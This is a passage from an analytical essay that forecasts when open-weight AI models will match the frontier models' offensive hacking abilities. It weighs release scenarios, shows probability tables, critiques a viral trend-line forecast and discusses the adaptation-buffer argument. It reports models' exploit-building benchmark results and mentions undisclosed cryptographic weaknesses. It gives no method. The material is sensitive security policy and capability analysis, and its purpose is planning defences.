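| Developers withhold the skill | 25% | 24 months | 2 | 12 to 48 months |

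The first scenario continues the recent pattern. Its median is near the long end of AISI's range because open-weight models have trailed by more on long attacks than on short tasks. Kimi K3 is a reason to expect a short lag, because it solved The Last Ones once, less than four months after the first model solved that network.

In the second scenario, Zero Energy needs something open-weight developers can't quickly copy. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 made progress on FrontierCyber, Irregular's harder set of tasks, but had no verified successes.

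In the third scenario, companies or governments hold the skill back. Moonshot has already tried a mild version of this by removing security-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The share of exploit tasks the model solved in the company's own test fell from 90.5 to 81.0 percent (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Its failure rate doubled, but it was still much better at these tasks than Kimi K3. Someone with the weights and enough computing power might also train the skill back in, though the cost is unclear.

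Moonshot's stated aim is also weaker than it sounds. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company doesn't want to publish weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Publishing a model equal to GPT-6 Astra would no longer do that once closed models have moved well past it. China's draft export controls could matter more. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. The outcome of this scenario could depend on whether publishing weights would count as an export.

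The formula then gives a probability for each date. For one year after release, the sum is 0.45 × 0.91 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.60.

| Open-weight equivalent by | Usual | Slow | Withheld | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 (6 months) | 35% | 4% | 2% | 18% |
| June 2027 (9 months) | 73% | 24% | 8% | 42% |
| September 2027 (12 months) | 91% | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| March 2028 (18 months) | 99% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
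| September 2028 (24 months) | 100% | 96% | 50% | 86% |

The combined probability reaches 10 percent in February 2027, 50 percent in about July 2027, and 90 percent in February 2029. The range is wide because nobody knows enough to justify a narrower one. A hospital that would suffer badly from an early release should plan for February 2027. An official deciding whether a restriction is worthwhile needs the whole table.

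Raising the chance that developers withhold the skill from 25 to 50 percent, and shrinking the other two scenarios in proportion, lowers the probability for September 2027 from 60 to 45 percent. News about Chinese export rules, or about Moonshot and Z.ai's next releases, should therefore change the forecast substantially. A government test showing that an open-weight model solves The Last Ones in most attempts should shift weight from the slow scenario to the usual one.

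Time passing without an open-weight equivalent is also evidence. If none has appeared by now, the chance of one by a later date t is

(P(t) − P(now)) / (1 − P(now))

If no open equivalent has appeared by December 2026, the forecast will hardly change, because it gave only about a 1 percent chance of one within the first three months. If none has appeared by March 2028, the usual scenario will be almost ruled out, and the probability of the withheld scenario will have risen from 25 to 76 percent. The chance of an open equivalent in the following six months would then be about 36 percent.

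### A trend line that reached zero

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, about June 2026) is a post based on a chart that was circulating on Twitter. The chart showed how many months the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December 2026.

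On that day Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, as Raschka found on another index from the same company.

Dborin did not really believe the line. The post repeats the exercise for 18 benchmarks from the same company, and the average gap stayed almost flat at just under five months. Much of the apparent progress came from coding, where the gap fell from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the gap grew a little. Five months is also longer than Raschka's 93 days, though an average over 18 tests needn't match an index.

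The forecast went wrong for three separate reasons. It relied on one index that coding could pull down. It also relied on a chart that people had shared because it was striking, and a chart with a flat line would probably not have spread on Twitter. Finally, the straight line had no reason to stop at zero. Extended into 2027, it puts the best closed models behind free ones, so their developers would be selling a product worse than one people could get for nothing. A forecaster using a trend in the lag should at least ask what could keep it going to the end point, just as anyone extending the price of sequencing a genome needed to ask about the next sequencing machine.

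### Other common errors

People often change the target after the forecast. When Z.ai announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3, Anthropic had already released the stronger Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent on ExploitBench to GLM-5.3's 54.4, and in a six-hour test it completed 247 attack-building tasks to GLM-5.3's 130, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. GLM-5.3 still trailed the frontier, but that isn't evidence against a forecast that it would match Mythos Preview. Defenders had been preparing for such a match since April.

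A lack of known attacks is some evidence about harm, but it can't show that a model lacks the forecast capability. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, according to an October essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, which Blanco summarises. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. People who predicted an immediate wave of attacks should take it into account. But attackers may need months to put a model to use, and a victim usually can't tell which model wrote the code.

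Counting from the wrong start date also causes errors. AISI published its Zero Energy result 89 days after GPT-6 Astra's release. Anyone who counts a ten-month lag from the publication date instead of the release date will expect the open copy about three months too late.

### Using the time

The best-known argument for planning around the lag is Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). Toner, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, argues that the first model with a dangerous ability costs so much that only a few companies can build it, but the cost then falls until many people can. Preventing that permanently would take ever more intrusive control over computers and the people who use them. She would instead use the time before the ability becomes widely available, which she calls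 an adaptation buffer, to strengthen defences.

The record since then partly supports her. In under five months, before anyone could download a comparable model, defenders in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That is a lot of useful work, though a flaw stays dangerous until users install the fix.

There are good objections to relying on the buffer:

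- It may be too short. Rewriting a program takes weeks, while replacing the old equipment in a power station can take years.
- Some threats, such as a new toxin, may have no good repair.
- Defenders may not notice the start. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."
- It helps only those with early access, as Anthropic's foreign partners found in June.

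The first two seem to me the most serious, and they apply much more to biology and physical infrastructure than to ordinary software. None of them shows that restricting access alone would work better. Restriction and adaptation can also work together, because each month a developer delays releasing weights allows another month for repairs.

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to make this choice about their own discoveries. In a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, they announced that each had separately found, while testing unreleased models, mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies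 have moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

A forecaster has little evidence here, because nobody outside the companies knows when their models first had this ability. Two separate discoveries suggest that a third may come soon, much as Diffie and Hellman made their discovery soon after GCHQ. The announcement may bring it closer, since other researchers now know there is something to find, but without the announcement few people would have had a reason to hurry. The companies' deadline, the end of June 2027, is a little under seven months after the statement, which is about the longest lag that AISI measured for hacking in 2026.

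Most organisations will probably take longer to switch than the two companies, given that browser makers were still removing weak 1990s ciphers in 2015. If the weakness affects encryption, switching also won't protect messages sent earlier, because anyone who recorded them in 2026 could still read them once they learn the method.
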